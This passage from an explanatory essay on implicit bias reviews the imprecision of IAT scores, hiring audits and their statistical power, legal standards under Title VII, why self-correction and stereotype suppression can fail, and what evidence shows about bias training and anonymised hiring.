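Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, calculated how much error surrounds a single score. They used data from Project Implicit, including 6,902 people who had taken an IAT on race, politics or self-esteem. For each person, a computer drew responses at random from the ones that person had actually given, allowing repeats, and calculated a new score. It did this 2,000 times, and the spread of the results showed how far the score depended on chance variation between trials. For the race test, the 95% confidence intervals at Project Implicit's cut-offs were:

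| D-score | Project Implicit's label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

A person told that they had no bias might have had a moderate one in either direction. The intervals are also too wide to separate neighbouring labels. Still, the IAT was the most precise of the six indirect measures that Cummins and Hussey compared. The share of people whose scores clearly differed from neutral was 49 percentage points higher with the IAT than with the affect misattribution procedure, and 58 points higher than with evaluative priming. Project Implicit has since stopped giving people these labels, and says on its website that nobody should use the test for diagnosis.

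If the manager's gender and career test is about as precise, his score of 0.35 is just high enough to conclude that he really was faster with the stereotypical pairing that day. A conclusion about him in general also has to allow for how much scores change between days. The usual formula for the error in a single score is the standard deviation of scores across people, multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the retest reliability. If managers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a reliability of .50, the error is 0.28, and the 95% interval around his score runs from about −0.20, a weak tendency against the stereotype, to 0.90, a strong tendency in favour of it.

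An employer therefore can't use single scores to rank managers by bias or decide who needs training. A lower score after the training would not show that the training worked either. Ratliff and Smith report that scores tend to move towards zero on a second test even when nothing has happened in between. However high the manager scores, the employer can't tell from the score whether he believes the stereotype, whether he already knew about it, or whether Laura lost the job because of it.

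Repeating the test would make the manager's score more precise, just as doctors take several blood pressure readings. Greenwald and colleagues cite a study in which the average of eight IATs, taken over two years, had a retest reliability of .89, which they consider more than enough to describe one person. But Cummins and Hussey point out that a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Eight tests might only show precisely that he responds cautiously when women and careers share a key.

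## How bias is detected from decisions and outcomes

Researchers can find out whether applicants' names influence employers without measuring the employers' attitudes. In a correspondence audit, they answer real job vacancies with matched applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's social category, such as a name, and then compare the employers' replies.

By 1970, researchers had tested British employers by post, but most later audits followed the model of *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented CVs, randomly giving each a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. A better CV also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with African-American-sounding names. Employers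 who called themselves an "Equal Opportunity Employer" in the advertisement discriminated just as much as the others.

### How an audit works

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), used the same method on a much larger scale. They chose 108 large companies and looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs to avoid raising suspicion. In each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with it were of one race. The researchers also chose each applicant's school and previous jobs at random. They monitored the applicants' phone numbers and email addresses for contact from the employer within 30 days.

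The two applications in a pair differed in more than their names, and sometimes the Black applicant had the better record. But across 83,643 applications these other differences nearly cancelled out, leaving the names as the only systematic difference between the groups. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants. They contacted White applicants at a higher rate in 12 of the 13 months of the study.

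A name can also suggest how rich someone's parents are, so employers might have been reacting to class. If so, applicants with Black names common in poorer families should have done worse than applicants with other Black names. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign of a class effect either.

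Kline and colleagues found a gap in contact rates of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. This is much smaller than the 50% in the earlier study, but such percentages depend heavily on how many applicants hear back. Kline and colleagues cite a 2018 audit by Agan and Starr in which a gap of 2.4 points came to 23% because employers replied to far fewer applicants. They also suspect that very large companies discriminate less than small ones.

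### Why one decision reveals almost nothing

Suppose that employers call back 250 of 1,000 White applicants and 230 of 1,000 equally good Black applicants, and that bias only ever turns a Black applicant's callback into a rejection. Then 20 of the 770 rejected Black applicants, or about one in 38, would have got a callback if they had been White. The other 750 would have been rejected anyway, and their rejection letters look the same as those sent to the 20.

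Bias may also hurt some applicants and help others in the same group. If 50 Black applicants lost a callback because of their race and 30 gained one, the totals would be the same as if 20 had lost one and none had gained one, but race would have decided 80 cases instead of 20.

Watching one employer for longer helps surprisingly little. Even with 100 applicants from each group, the measured gap in callback rates has a standard error of about six percentage points, three times the size of the true gap. An employer with exactly this bias would, by chance, call back more Black applicants than White ones about a third of the time.

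The usual formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,150

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and 0.02 is the gap. The two products in the second bracket measure how much the outcomes vary by chance. A manager who judged 500 applications a year, half from each group, would need almost 29 years to reach that number. An audit can use fewer applications because sending both members of a pair to the same vacancy removes some of the chance variation, but a manager's ordinary applicants are not matched in pairs. Even a manager who kept perfect records and wanted to know would be unlikely to detect a bias of this size.

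### Where discrimination is concentrated

Kline and colleagues faced the same difficulty with individual companies. Each company received at most about 1,000 applications, too few to detect a two-point gap reliably. But after removing variation due to chance, they estimated that the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Most companies discriminated mildly and a few heavily, with the worst fifth accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

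The researchers used the results from all 108 companies to estimate how common discrimination was, then used that estimate to interpret each company's own results. They identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. Their method allows for 5% of the companies it identifies to be wrongly identified, or about one of the 23. Racial gaps were smaller among federal contractors and among companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers. The second finding suggests that how a company organises its recruitment matters, though the audit did not assign companies to centralised or decentralised recruitment.

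An overall average can hide gender bias. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, with some companies favouring men and others women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) also found no significant overall gender gap across 37 American audits with 243,202 applications, but the proportion of women in an occupation predicted which sex employers favoured. In jobs done mostly by women, White women got more callbacks than White men, while Black women had no such advantage. The 37 audits include the one by Kline and colleagues, so the two findings are not independent.

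Other recent reviews look at when and where employers and landlords discriminate. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) combines 2,928 results from audits around the world between 2000 and 2024. The racial gap was about 15% larger in hiring than in rental housing. Discrimination against people from disadvantaged social backgrounds was about 43% greater in housing than in hiring, perhaps because landlords worry about unpaid rent. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalyses audits with more than 1.4 million applications and finds that discrimination rises when unemployment is high. An employer with many good applicants loses little by rejecting one, whether or not he knows why he did it.

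### Did the employer know?

An audit is excellent evidence that applicants' names affected employers' decisions, but almost no evidence of whether the employers were aware of this, so it can't separate implicit bias from explicit bias. It records the same missing callbacks whether a recruiter rejects Black applicants on purpose or sincerely finds their experience a little thin. Kline and colleagues therefore leave open whether the patterns they found come from official hiring practices or staff members' implicit biases.

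Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, try to get further by looking for contradictions in one person's choices. They imagine a hiring manager who chooses between two candidates at a time:

| Candidates | Choice |
|---|---|
| Woman with an MBA, man with an MBA | Woman |
| Man with an MBA, woman with a PhD | Man |
| Woman with a PhD, man with a PhD | Woman |
| Man with a PhD, woman with an MBA | Man |

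The manager chooses the woman with the MBA over the man with the MBA, the man with the MBA over the woman with the PhD, the woman with the PhD over the man with the PhD, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA. No ranking of the four candidates fits these choices, so a fixed opinion about women or about degrees can't alone explain them. He chooses the woman when the candidates differ only in gender, but the man when their degrees also differ.

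Cunningham and de Quidt explain this by splitting a candidate's value into two parts. The explicit part stays the same whoever the rival is, but the implicit part gains influence as gender is mixed with other differences, which they call dilution. Suppose the manager regards the two degrees as equally good and explicitly values being a woman at 2 points. His implicit preference adds some points to a man and takes the same number from a woman. If it is worth 0.5 points when the degrees match, the woman wins by 1.5 to 0.5. If it is worth 1.5 points when they differ, the man wins by 1.5 to 0.5.

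"Implicit" here describes a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the person is aware of the bias. Cunningham and de Quidt show that the pattern can arise in three ways, only the last of which requires the bias to be unconscious. The manager may prefer men but obey a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. He may want to hide his preference for men, from others or from himself, and find this easier when the candidates' degrees differ. Or he may have a good feeling about the male candidate without knowing that gender is the source, and discount the feeling only when nothing but gender could have caused it.

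Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, looked for the pattern in a laboratory in Berlin. 80 people took a general knowledge quiz, a word puzzle and a logic test. Another 240 people then acted as employers and chose one candidate from each of several pairs. They knew each candidate's gender and whether the candidate had a certificate for scoring in the top 30% on the quiz or the puzzle. Employers could earn €6 for picking whoever had done better on the logic test. Men and women had done about equally well on it, though the candidates believed that men were better. The employers never met the candidates, and their choices did not affect the candidates' pay, so a dislike of working with women could not explain the results.

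When a man and a woman had the same certificate, employers chose the man 57% of the time. When the certificates differed, employers could give a reason other than gender for either choice, and they chose the man 58% of the time. On average, having this excuse made no significant difference. When only one candidate had a certificate, gender had no significant effect on the choice.

The evidence for implicit discrimination comes from the 13% of employers who picked the woman both times when the certificates matched. When the certificates differed, 62.5% of this group picked the man if he had the knowledge certificate, and 66.7% picked him if he had the word certificate. Each employer saw only one of these versions, but the two figures set a minimum, as with the 200 managers whose applications had swapped names. At least 62.5 + 66.7 − 100 = 29.2% of the group would have picked the man whichever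 certificate he had. The maximum is the smaller figure, 62.5%. Because the group is 13% of all employers, the paper's estimate is that 4–8% of all employers discriminated implicitly against women.

That estimate rests on about 31 people, of whom 20 chose the man, and the test of whether the minimum was above zero gave a p-value of .052, just above the usual .05 cutoff. The roughly 30% of employers who declined to favour either sex when the certificates matched showed no sign of favouring men when the certificates differed. The choices also don't show whether any bias among the 31 people was unconscious. As Barron and colleagues mention, many German organisations have an explicit policy of hiring the woman when two candidates are equally qualified. An employer who thought men were better at logic could have consciously followed that rule when the certificates matched, then chosen the man when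 they differed and the rule no longer applied. The experiment is better evidence that an excuse can change some people's behaviour than that those people were unaware of their bias.

Researchers can also combine an audit with a test of the recruiters. Rooth (2010), in *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring*, drew on two Swedish field experiments in which employers received applications with Arab-Muslim and Swedish names. Some of the recruiters later took the IAT and answered direct questions about the two groups. Recruiters whose IAT scores were one standard deviation more negative towards Arab-Muslim men were five percentage points less likely to have invited an Arab-Muslim applicant to an interview. An earlier version of the paper reports that scores on the IAT for the performance stereotype had no such link with invitations for applicants with Swedish names, so the high scorers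 were not just recruiters who rejected everyone. Recruiters' answers to the direct questions correlated only weakly with their IAT scores.

This is unusually good evidence that an indirect measure relates to decisions with real consequences, but weaker evidence that the recruiters were unaware of holding the stereotype. A recruiter who knowingly thinks Arab-Muslim men are less productive would probably also score high on the measure, turn them down, and understate that belief to a researcher.

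### Monitoring an organisation's own records

Most employers will never take part in an audit, but they already have records of whom they hired, promoted and dismissed. *Implicit-Bias Remedies* (Greenwald et al., 2022) recommends routinely searching these records for disparities between groups, much as health authorities track disease. A disparity sometimes has an obvious fix, and if not, it at least suggests who should look for one. The method works whether a disparity comes from implicit bias, explicit bias or a badly designed rule, so employers can act without first determining what their managers were aware of.

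The price is that real applicants, unlike invented ones, differ in many ways besides their group. Here is a firm with two departments that treat men and women exactly alike:

| | Share hired | Men who apply | Men hired | Women who apply | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 30% | 800 | 240 | 200 | 60 |
| Marketing | 10% | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Whole firm | | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 | 140 |

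The firm hires 26% of male applicants and 14% of female applicants, but only because more women apply to the department with fewer places. An analyst who compares men and women within each department finds no gap, which is the right answer in this case.

But the same adjustment can also hide bias. If recruiters had steered women who wanted engineering jobs towards marketing, the comparison within departments would still show no sign of bias. Adjusting for performance ratings can cause the same problem. A gap in promotions may disappear when the analyst compares people with equal ratings, but if a manager rated Maria lower than Mark for the same outburst, the ratings are already biased. Before adjusting for any factor, the analyst has to consider whether bias could have influenced it, and often can't determine this from the records alone.

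Monitoring therefore works best for large disparities. Kline and colleagues quote an example from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Black people make up 20% of a company's applicants for manufacturing jobs, but the company fills 87 of these jobs over six years without hiring any of them. If every applicant had the same chance, the probability of this would be 0.8 to the power of 87, or about one in 270 million. Luck can't explain this result, though a difference in qualifications still might. Detecting a gap of two points requires the sample sizes calculated above, and a single department will rarely make enough decisions.

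### Intent and effect in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, and people can prove a violation in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule excludes more of one group. It can be proved without showing intent, but an employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from 2019. The EEOC sued a retail chain after staff at two shops told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, and it sued a trucking company over a physical test that allegedly excluded more women than men.

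Implicit bias fits neither category neatly. A manager who marks Laura down without noticing has treated her differently because of her sex, but he did not intend to. However, the Supreme Court held in 1977 that courts can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from the difference in treatment alone, and that large statistical disparities may be enough to start a case. Kline and colleagues consider it unclear whether an audit alone would be enough to win a disparate treatment case, although it might show investigators where to look.

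Disparate impact claims once seemed the more promising route. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed them against managers' subjective judgments, and the leading opinion warned that subconscious stereotypes could persist without any intent to discriminate. But in 2011 the court stopped a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former Walmart employees, all women. They argued that the company had let local managers decide pay and promotions as they liked, and that the results favoured men. The court found that leaving decisions to thousands of managers was not a common practice that all the women could challenge together. The ruling made it harder to use pooled figures that make a small bias visible.

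Federal enforcement changed sharply in 2025. In January President Trump revoked the 1965 order under which the Labor Department had audited federal contractors for discrimination by race and sex. Kline and colleagues had hoped their method would help target those audits. In April, in *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The EEOC decided to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

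Workers themselves kept the right to sue employers for disparate impact, because Congress had written it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But an applicant who suspects bias usually knows only the decision in her own case, and the employer holds the records of all the others.

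## Why implicit bias is hard to control, and what reduces it

An employer whose records show that a department hires too few women might ask its managers to correct their own judgments. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that to do this, a person has to notice that something unwanted is influencing the judgment, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of the influence, and be able to adjust the judgment.

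The manager choosing between David and Laura meets different obstacles depending on whether his stereotype about working mothers is explicit or implicit:

| | Explicit stereotype | Implicit stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the influence | He knows he expects women to leave, so he can suspect that this is affecting him | He believes he is judging only experience and education |
| Wanting to correct it | He may think the stereotype is true and see nothing to correct | He would probably want to, if he noticed |
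| Knowing its direction and size | He knows it counts against Laura, but not by how much | He knows neither |
| Being able to adjust | He can raise her rating, given time | He could raise it too, but her degree would still look less relevant to him |

An employer can give the first manager a reason to correct himself, such as the risk of a lawsuit, but that risk does little to change the second manager's behavior because he already thinks he is being fair.

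All four conditions have to hold at once. If a manager met each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others, he would correct himself successfully in only 24% of cases (0.7⁴). Training that made him notice every influence but did nothing else would raise this to 34%.

The size of the influence is especially hard to know. Suppose the manager gives Laura 6 out of 10 but would have given the same application 7 with David's name on it. If he adds half a point, he has corrected too little, and if he adds two, he is favouring her for being a woman. He can't tell from his past decisions whether he is correcting too little or too much, because it can take thousands of applications to detect a small bias.

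Russell Fazio's MODE model (short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants") predicts that people will override a first reaction only when they have both the motivation and the opportunity, meaning enough time and attention. *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014) describes a 2004 experiment that fits the model. Participants rated men and women equally as leaders unless they were distracted by another task, in which case they rated the men as more competent. The undistracted participants seem to have corrected for the stereotype without being asked. The model is less useful for a manager who has time and cares about fairness but doesn't notice a biased reaction to override.

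### When correction goes too far

Drawing people's attention to an influence can reverse it instead of removing it. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students did a task that brought certain traits to mind, then a seemingly unrelated one in which they judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. Their judgments shifted towards those traits, but when the researchers reminded students of the first task, their judgments shifted the other way. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of such experiments, in which awareness sometimes removed a bias and sometimes reduced it too little, too much or not at all.

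Khan and colleagues found a similar reversal with views about gender. They asked 130 White female students to read a conversation in which Ann tells Jim that she is getting Bs and Cs. In one version, Jim asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor, which might be kind or condescending. Women with traditional views thought better of Jim than women with egalitarian views did. But among women whom the researchers had first asked to adjust for anything that might bias them, those with egalitarian views thought better of him.

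Khan and colleagues use "bias" to mean a person's general outlook on gender, so egalitarian views count as a bias too. Their instructions did not mention gender, which suggests that the women worked out the direction of their bias for themselves but misjudged its size. The same paper cites a 2004 study in which people who were especially anxious to avoid disputes about race corrected for favourable reactions as well as unfavourable ones. As a result, some people low in prejudice judged a Black man more harshly.

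Overcorrection is a particular risk when a bias is small. If a stereotype keeps a few women from being hired each year, a manager who raises his rating of every woman he was about to reject will change far more decisions than the stereotype did.

### Trying not to think about it

Instead of adjusting his rating, the manager could try not to think about Laura's future children. Daniel Wegner argued that suppressing a thought starts two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks whether the unwanted thought has come back, which takes almost no effort but lets the thought come to mind easily. When a person is tired or hurried, the search becomes less effective while the checking continues.

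*Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy* (Monteith, Sherman and Devine, 1998) describes an experiment in which Wegner and two colleagues had participants finish sentences such as "Women who go out with a lot of men are...". The researchers asked some participants not to be sexist. This group wrote fewer sexist endings than the other participants when they had ten seconds to answer, but more when they had to answer immediately.

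The thought may also return more strongly once people stop trying to suppress it, which psychologists call rebound. Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994) reported three experiments on this in *Out of mind but back in sight*. Participants spent five minutes describing a typical day in the life of a skinhead shown in a photograph, and half were told to avoid stereotypes. Those participants wrote less stereotyped descriptions, but when they then described a second skinhead without any such instruction, they used more stereotypes than the other participants.

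In the second experiment, participants expected to meet the skinhead, whose belongings were on a chair. Those who had suppressed the stereotype sat further from that chair. In the third, participants who had suppressed the stereotype were quicker to recognise words related to it, so suppression seems to have left it more active than before.

Macrae and two colleagues later found a similar rebound in descriptions of male hairdressers by people who had avoided the stereotype without being told to. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a meta-analysis, found a small to moderate rebound for unwanted thoughts in general. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies and found a rebound after suppression whether or not people had a second task to distract them. During suppression, the thought came back more often only if people were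 distracted.

These meta-analyses support the general mechanism, but they are not replications of the skinhead experiments. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, however, people practised suppressing their fears, and the fears had not rebounded three months later. People who have spent years trying not to stereotype women may also be better at it than students who had never had a reason to avoid stereotyping skinheads. Monteith and colleagues argued that a person's level of prejudice probably matters, and that it would be premature to advise people to give up suppressing stereotypes.

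Having something else to think about may help. *The role of perspective-taking in suppressing stereotypes about mathematics* cites earlier findings that the rebound is smaller when people have a replacement thought ready, such as a red Volkswagen whenever a white bear comes to mind. When the manager finds himself thinking about maternity leave, he could ask himself what Laura achieved in her last job.

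### What time pressure does

In 2001 Keith Payne developed a task that shows how a stereotype and a person's control over it combine to produce a mistake. A Black or White face appears briefly before a picture of a gun or a tool, and the participant has to identify the object. With no deadline, Payne's participants recognised guns faster after Black faces. With only half a second to respond, they also mistook tools for guns more often after Black faces.

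Payne analysed the errors with a method called process dissociation. It divides responses into those that depend on control, meaning the ability to respond to the object itself, and those that depend on automatic bias, which takes over when control fails. On matching trials, such as a gun after a Black face, control and the stereotype lead to the same answer. On opposing trials, such as a tool after a Black face, they lead to different answers. If C is the probability that control succeeds, and A is the probability of a stereotyped response when it fails, then:

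Correct responses on matching trials = C + (1 − C) × A

Stereotypic errors on opposing trials = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the error rate by (1 − C) gives A. Suppose a police officer is right on 90% of matching trials and makes a stereotypic error on 30% of opposing trials. C is .90 − .30 = .60, and A is .30 ÷ .40 = .75. So when control fails, the officer answers "gun" after a Black face three times out of four, compared with half the time for an unbiased guesser.

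If time pressure reduces C to .40 and A stays the same, the officer makes more stereotypic errors:

| | C | A | Stereotypic errors | Errors with unbiased guessing (A = .50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | .60 | .75 | .30 | .20 |
| Time pressure | .40 | .75 | .45 | .30 |

Although the stereotype is no stronger, the errors it adds to those from unbiased guessing rise from 10 percentage points to 15. Payne's results showed the same pattern, in which the deadline reduced control but left automatic bias roughly unchanged. An employer or police force could therefore reduce stereotyped errors by giving people more time. In the unhurried case, raising C from .60 to .70 would lower the error rate from 30% to 22.5%. Halving the stereotype's pull, by moving A from .75 halfway to .50, would lower it only to 25%.

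The calculation assumes that the stereotype has no influence when control succeeds, and it doesn't show whether people are aware of their errors. Gawronski and colleagues cite research from 2005 suggesting that people can avoid these errors if they have enough time. More time won't help if they never see the object properly, as may have happened in Correll's experiment with the 175-millisecond pictures.

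Warning people against bias can make their answers more biased. In 2002 Payne, Alan Lambert and Larry Jacoby asked some participants not to let race influence their answers and asked others to use race deliberately. Both groups made more stereotyped errors than participants who had heard nothing about race. Mentioning race increased automatic bias without improving control, much as Wegner's theory would predict.

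### Changing the associations themselves

If the manager no longer linked women with leaving, he would have nothing to correct. In 2014 Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways of lowering scores on the race IAT in studies with 17,021 people, and eight worked. The most effective was a vivid story in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. Asking participants to imagine another person's perspective or think about egalitarian values did not lower their scores.

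In a 2016 follow-up, which included the experiment on 18 campuses, Lai and his colleagues tested the eight successful methods and one new one on 6,321 people. The initial improvement had vanished by the second test, a few hours to a few days later.

Other promising methods have failed when researchers repeated them. In 2001, Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald lowered race IAT scores by showing people pictures of admired Black people and notorious White people. Two close replications, part of a series of experiments with 6,953 people, found no change. A 2015 article in *Science* reported that replaying sounds from a training session while people napped reduced racial and gender bias on the test. Humiston and Wamsley found no such effect, though with only 31 students they could have missed a modest one.

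Lowering people's scores on indirect measures matters little if they treat others no better. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change such scores. Many succeeded, though the changes were usually smaller than 0.30 standard deviations. The effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not account for them.

This is evidence against trying to reduce discrimination by lowering IAT scores, but it doesn't prove that associations have no effect on behaviour. Most of the studies involved a single session, and the expected effect is tiny. Suppose that scores correlate at .15 with some behaviour, entirely because associations cause the behaviour. Lowering scores by 0.30 standard deviations would then change behaviour by 0.30 × .15 = 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 7,700 people in each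 group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. So even if the theory behind these methods is right, a brief exercise that slightly lowers scores is not much use to an employer.

### Showing people their own bias

Some studies have found that people change their behaviour when they receive evidence of bias in their own work. Alberto Alesina and three colleagues studied teachers in Italian middle schools. The teachers gave immigrant children lower marks than Italian children who had the same results on tests marked by people who didn't know whose they were. Among mathematics teachers, those with higher IAT scores marked immigrant children down more.

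The researchers then told the teachers their IAT scores, randomly choosing who learned them before giving that term's marks and who learned them after. Teachers who learned their scores beforehand gave immigrants higher marks.

The experiment is unusual because it changed real decisions, but it also shows the risk of overcorrection. Literature teachers raised their marks too, although their IAT scores had shown no link with how they marked immigrants. Alesina and his colleagues acknowledged that feedback might change the behaviour of people who had not been biased. A single IAT score is also too imprecise for a teacher to work out how much to adjust. Some teachers may have marked more generously only because they knew researchers were interested in how they treated immigrants.

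Professional basketball referees received a more public kind of feedback in May 2007, when American newspapers covered a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. The study had found that referees called more fouls on players of a different race. Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope later reported in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* that the pattern had continued in the seasons between the end of the original data and the publicity, then disappeared. They thought the referees had probably changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias.

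The evidence came from the referees' own decisions, so they did not have to believe anything about their hidden attitudes. But there was no comparison group of referees who missed the news, and those who read it also learned that economists were counting the fouls they called. A referee who had knowingly favoured players of his own race would have had just as good a reason to stop.

Prompt feedback also helps in the laboratory. In *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, participants responded to pairings that went against stereotypes about jobs. Those who were told how well they were doing became faster and more accurate, while those who only practised became faster but no more accurate. A manager rarely gets such feedback, because nobody can tell him whether Laura would have been the better choice.

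People may also reject the evidence. Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) point out that people find it threatening to learn they have acted in a biased way, and often become defensive. They ran four experiments, with more than 2,500 participants, on ways to reduce this defensiveness. A manager who is told he is biased but dismisses the test as nonsense still does not meet Wilson and Brekke's first condition.

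### What training achieves

Most employers offer general lessons about bias instead of evidence about each person's decisions. In April 2018, the manager of a Starbucks in Philadelphia called the police about two Black men who were waiting for an acquaintance. The company then closed its stores for half a day to train 175,000 employees (Gawronski and colleagues). *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) cites an estimate that companies spend $8 billion a year on such training. Yet experiments with adults outside the laboratory make up less than 1% of research on reducing prejudice.

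Edward Chang and colleagues ran one of these experiments at a large professional services firm. Employees took an hour of online training on gender bias, bias in general or, for comparison, an unrelated topic. Schmader and colleagues report that those who learned about bias became more supportive of women and more willing to acknowledge that gender bias was a problem. But when they later had the chance to mentor new colleagues or nominate someone for recognition, they did no more for women than the comparison group did.

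Police training has had similarly disappointing results. Robert Worden and colleagues studied a one-day course for the New York City Police Department, which trained its officers in stages so the researchers could compare trained and untrained officers. Officers learned about implicit bias, but the study found no clear effect on racial disparities in stops, arrests or the use of force. In 2023 Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek reported on a similar day of training for 3,764 officers from across the United States. It increased their knowledge, their concern about bias and their intention to do something about it. A month later they still knew more, but they were no more concerned than before the training and no more likely to be using the strategies it taught.

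A Chicago police course on judgment in general worked better. Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah taught officers to consider several explanations for what they were seeing before settling on one. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,070 officers to take the course or not. Trained officers used force less, made fewer discretionary arrests and arrested fewer Black people, though they were just as active on patrol.

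The Chicago course addresses the kind of mistake that kept Maria from being promoted. An officer who sees a man reaching into his jacket and considers what else he might be doing can catch a biased interpretation without knowing that race produced it. The trial doesn't show whether the trained officers were less biased or simply more careful with everyone, but people who avoid a needless arrest benefit either way.

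Training may also work better when people can use it immediately. In 2025 Cansin Arslan and colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment in which a large international company showed some of its managers a short video on diversity just before they began considering applicants. Those managers made more diverse hires. This is good evidence that timing can matter, but not that the managers had been unaware of a bias, since they may have learned from the video what the company wanted.

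Patricia Devine and her colleagues treat bias as a habit that people can break with practice. They randomly chose which of 92 departments or groups of departments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison would receive a workshop on gender bias and ways to overcome it. In the departments that took part, the share of women among newly hired academics rose by an estimated 18 percentage points, while it stayed about the same in the others. The main test narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each department hired few people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

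Compulsory training may do harm. Schmader and colleagues cite research on American companies, which found that in the five years after training became compulsory, the proportion of managers who were Black women fell by 9% and the proportion who were Asian women fell by 5%. Voluntary training had somewhat better results. However, companies chose their own policies, and those that made training compulsory may already have had more serious problems. Another review suggests that people resent compulsory courses but may still behave better after taking them.

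Schmader and colleagues attribute many of these failures to training that doesn't match the cause of the bias. They call a bias implicit if a person who wants to be fair is either unaware of it or unable to control it, which is a broader definition than one based on awareness alone. A lecture on hidden stereotypes might help someone who is unaware of their bias, but not someone who is too rushed to control it or doesn't want to.

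### Procedures that need no self-knowledge

An employer can also change how managers make decisions, so that they don't have to notice their own bias. If the employer removes names from applications, the manager can't hold Laura's name against her, knowingly or not.

The best-known example comes from American orchestras, many of which began putting a screen between auditioning musicians and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used audition records to compare how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They estimated that the screen made a woman 50% more likely to get through some preliminary rounds, and concluded that it had increased the number of women in orchestras.

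The evidence that blind auditions helped women is weaker than its fame suggests. Without the adjustment for individual musicians, women did worse on average behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse argued that this was because blind auditions had attracted more women, including weaker players. But relatively few musicians had auditioned under both conditions, many of the estimates were very imprecise, and the screen seemed to hurt women in semi-finals. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen separately argued that the data did not support strong conclusions. A screen does prevent a jury from responding to a woman's appearance, but it is uncertain how much difference this made.

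Trials in hiring have produced mixed results, partly because employers do not all have the same bias:

| Trial | Effect of hiding applicants' identity |
|---|---|
| City of Gothenburg, Sweden | Women and people of non-Western origin got more interviews, but only women got more job offers |
| French companies that volunteered | Applicants from minorities got fewer interviews |
| Australian public service | Reviewers shortlisted fewer women and more men |

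In Gothenburg, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans compared districts that hid job applicants' identities with districts that did not. Where identities were hidden, applicants of non-Western origin got through the first stage more often, but they gained nothing at the interview, where the employer could see them.

The French trial, by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, seems to have attracted companies that already treated minorities well. When their recruiters could see names, they may have made allowances for a minority applicant's employment gap or weaker school, which anonymity stopped them from doing. In the Australian trial, more than 2,100 public servants reviewed the same applications with or without identifying details, and those who saw the details slightly favoured women. Removing names prevents bias for or against a group at that stage, so an employer should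 find out which groups its managers favour before removing them.

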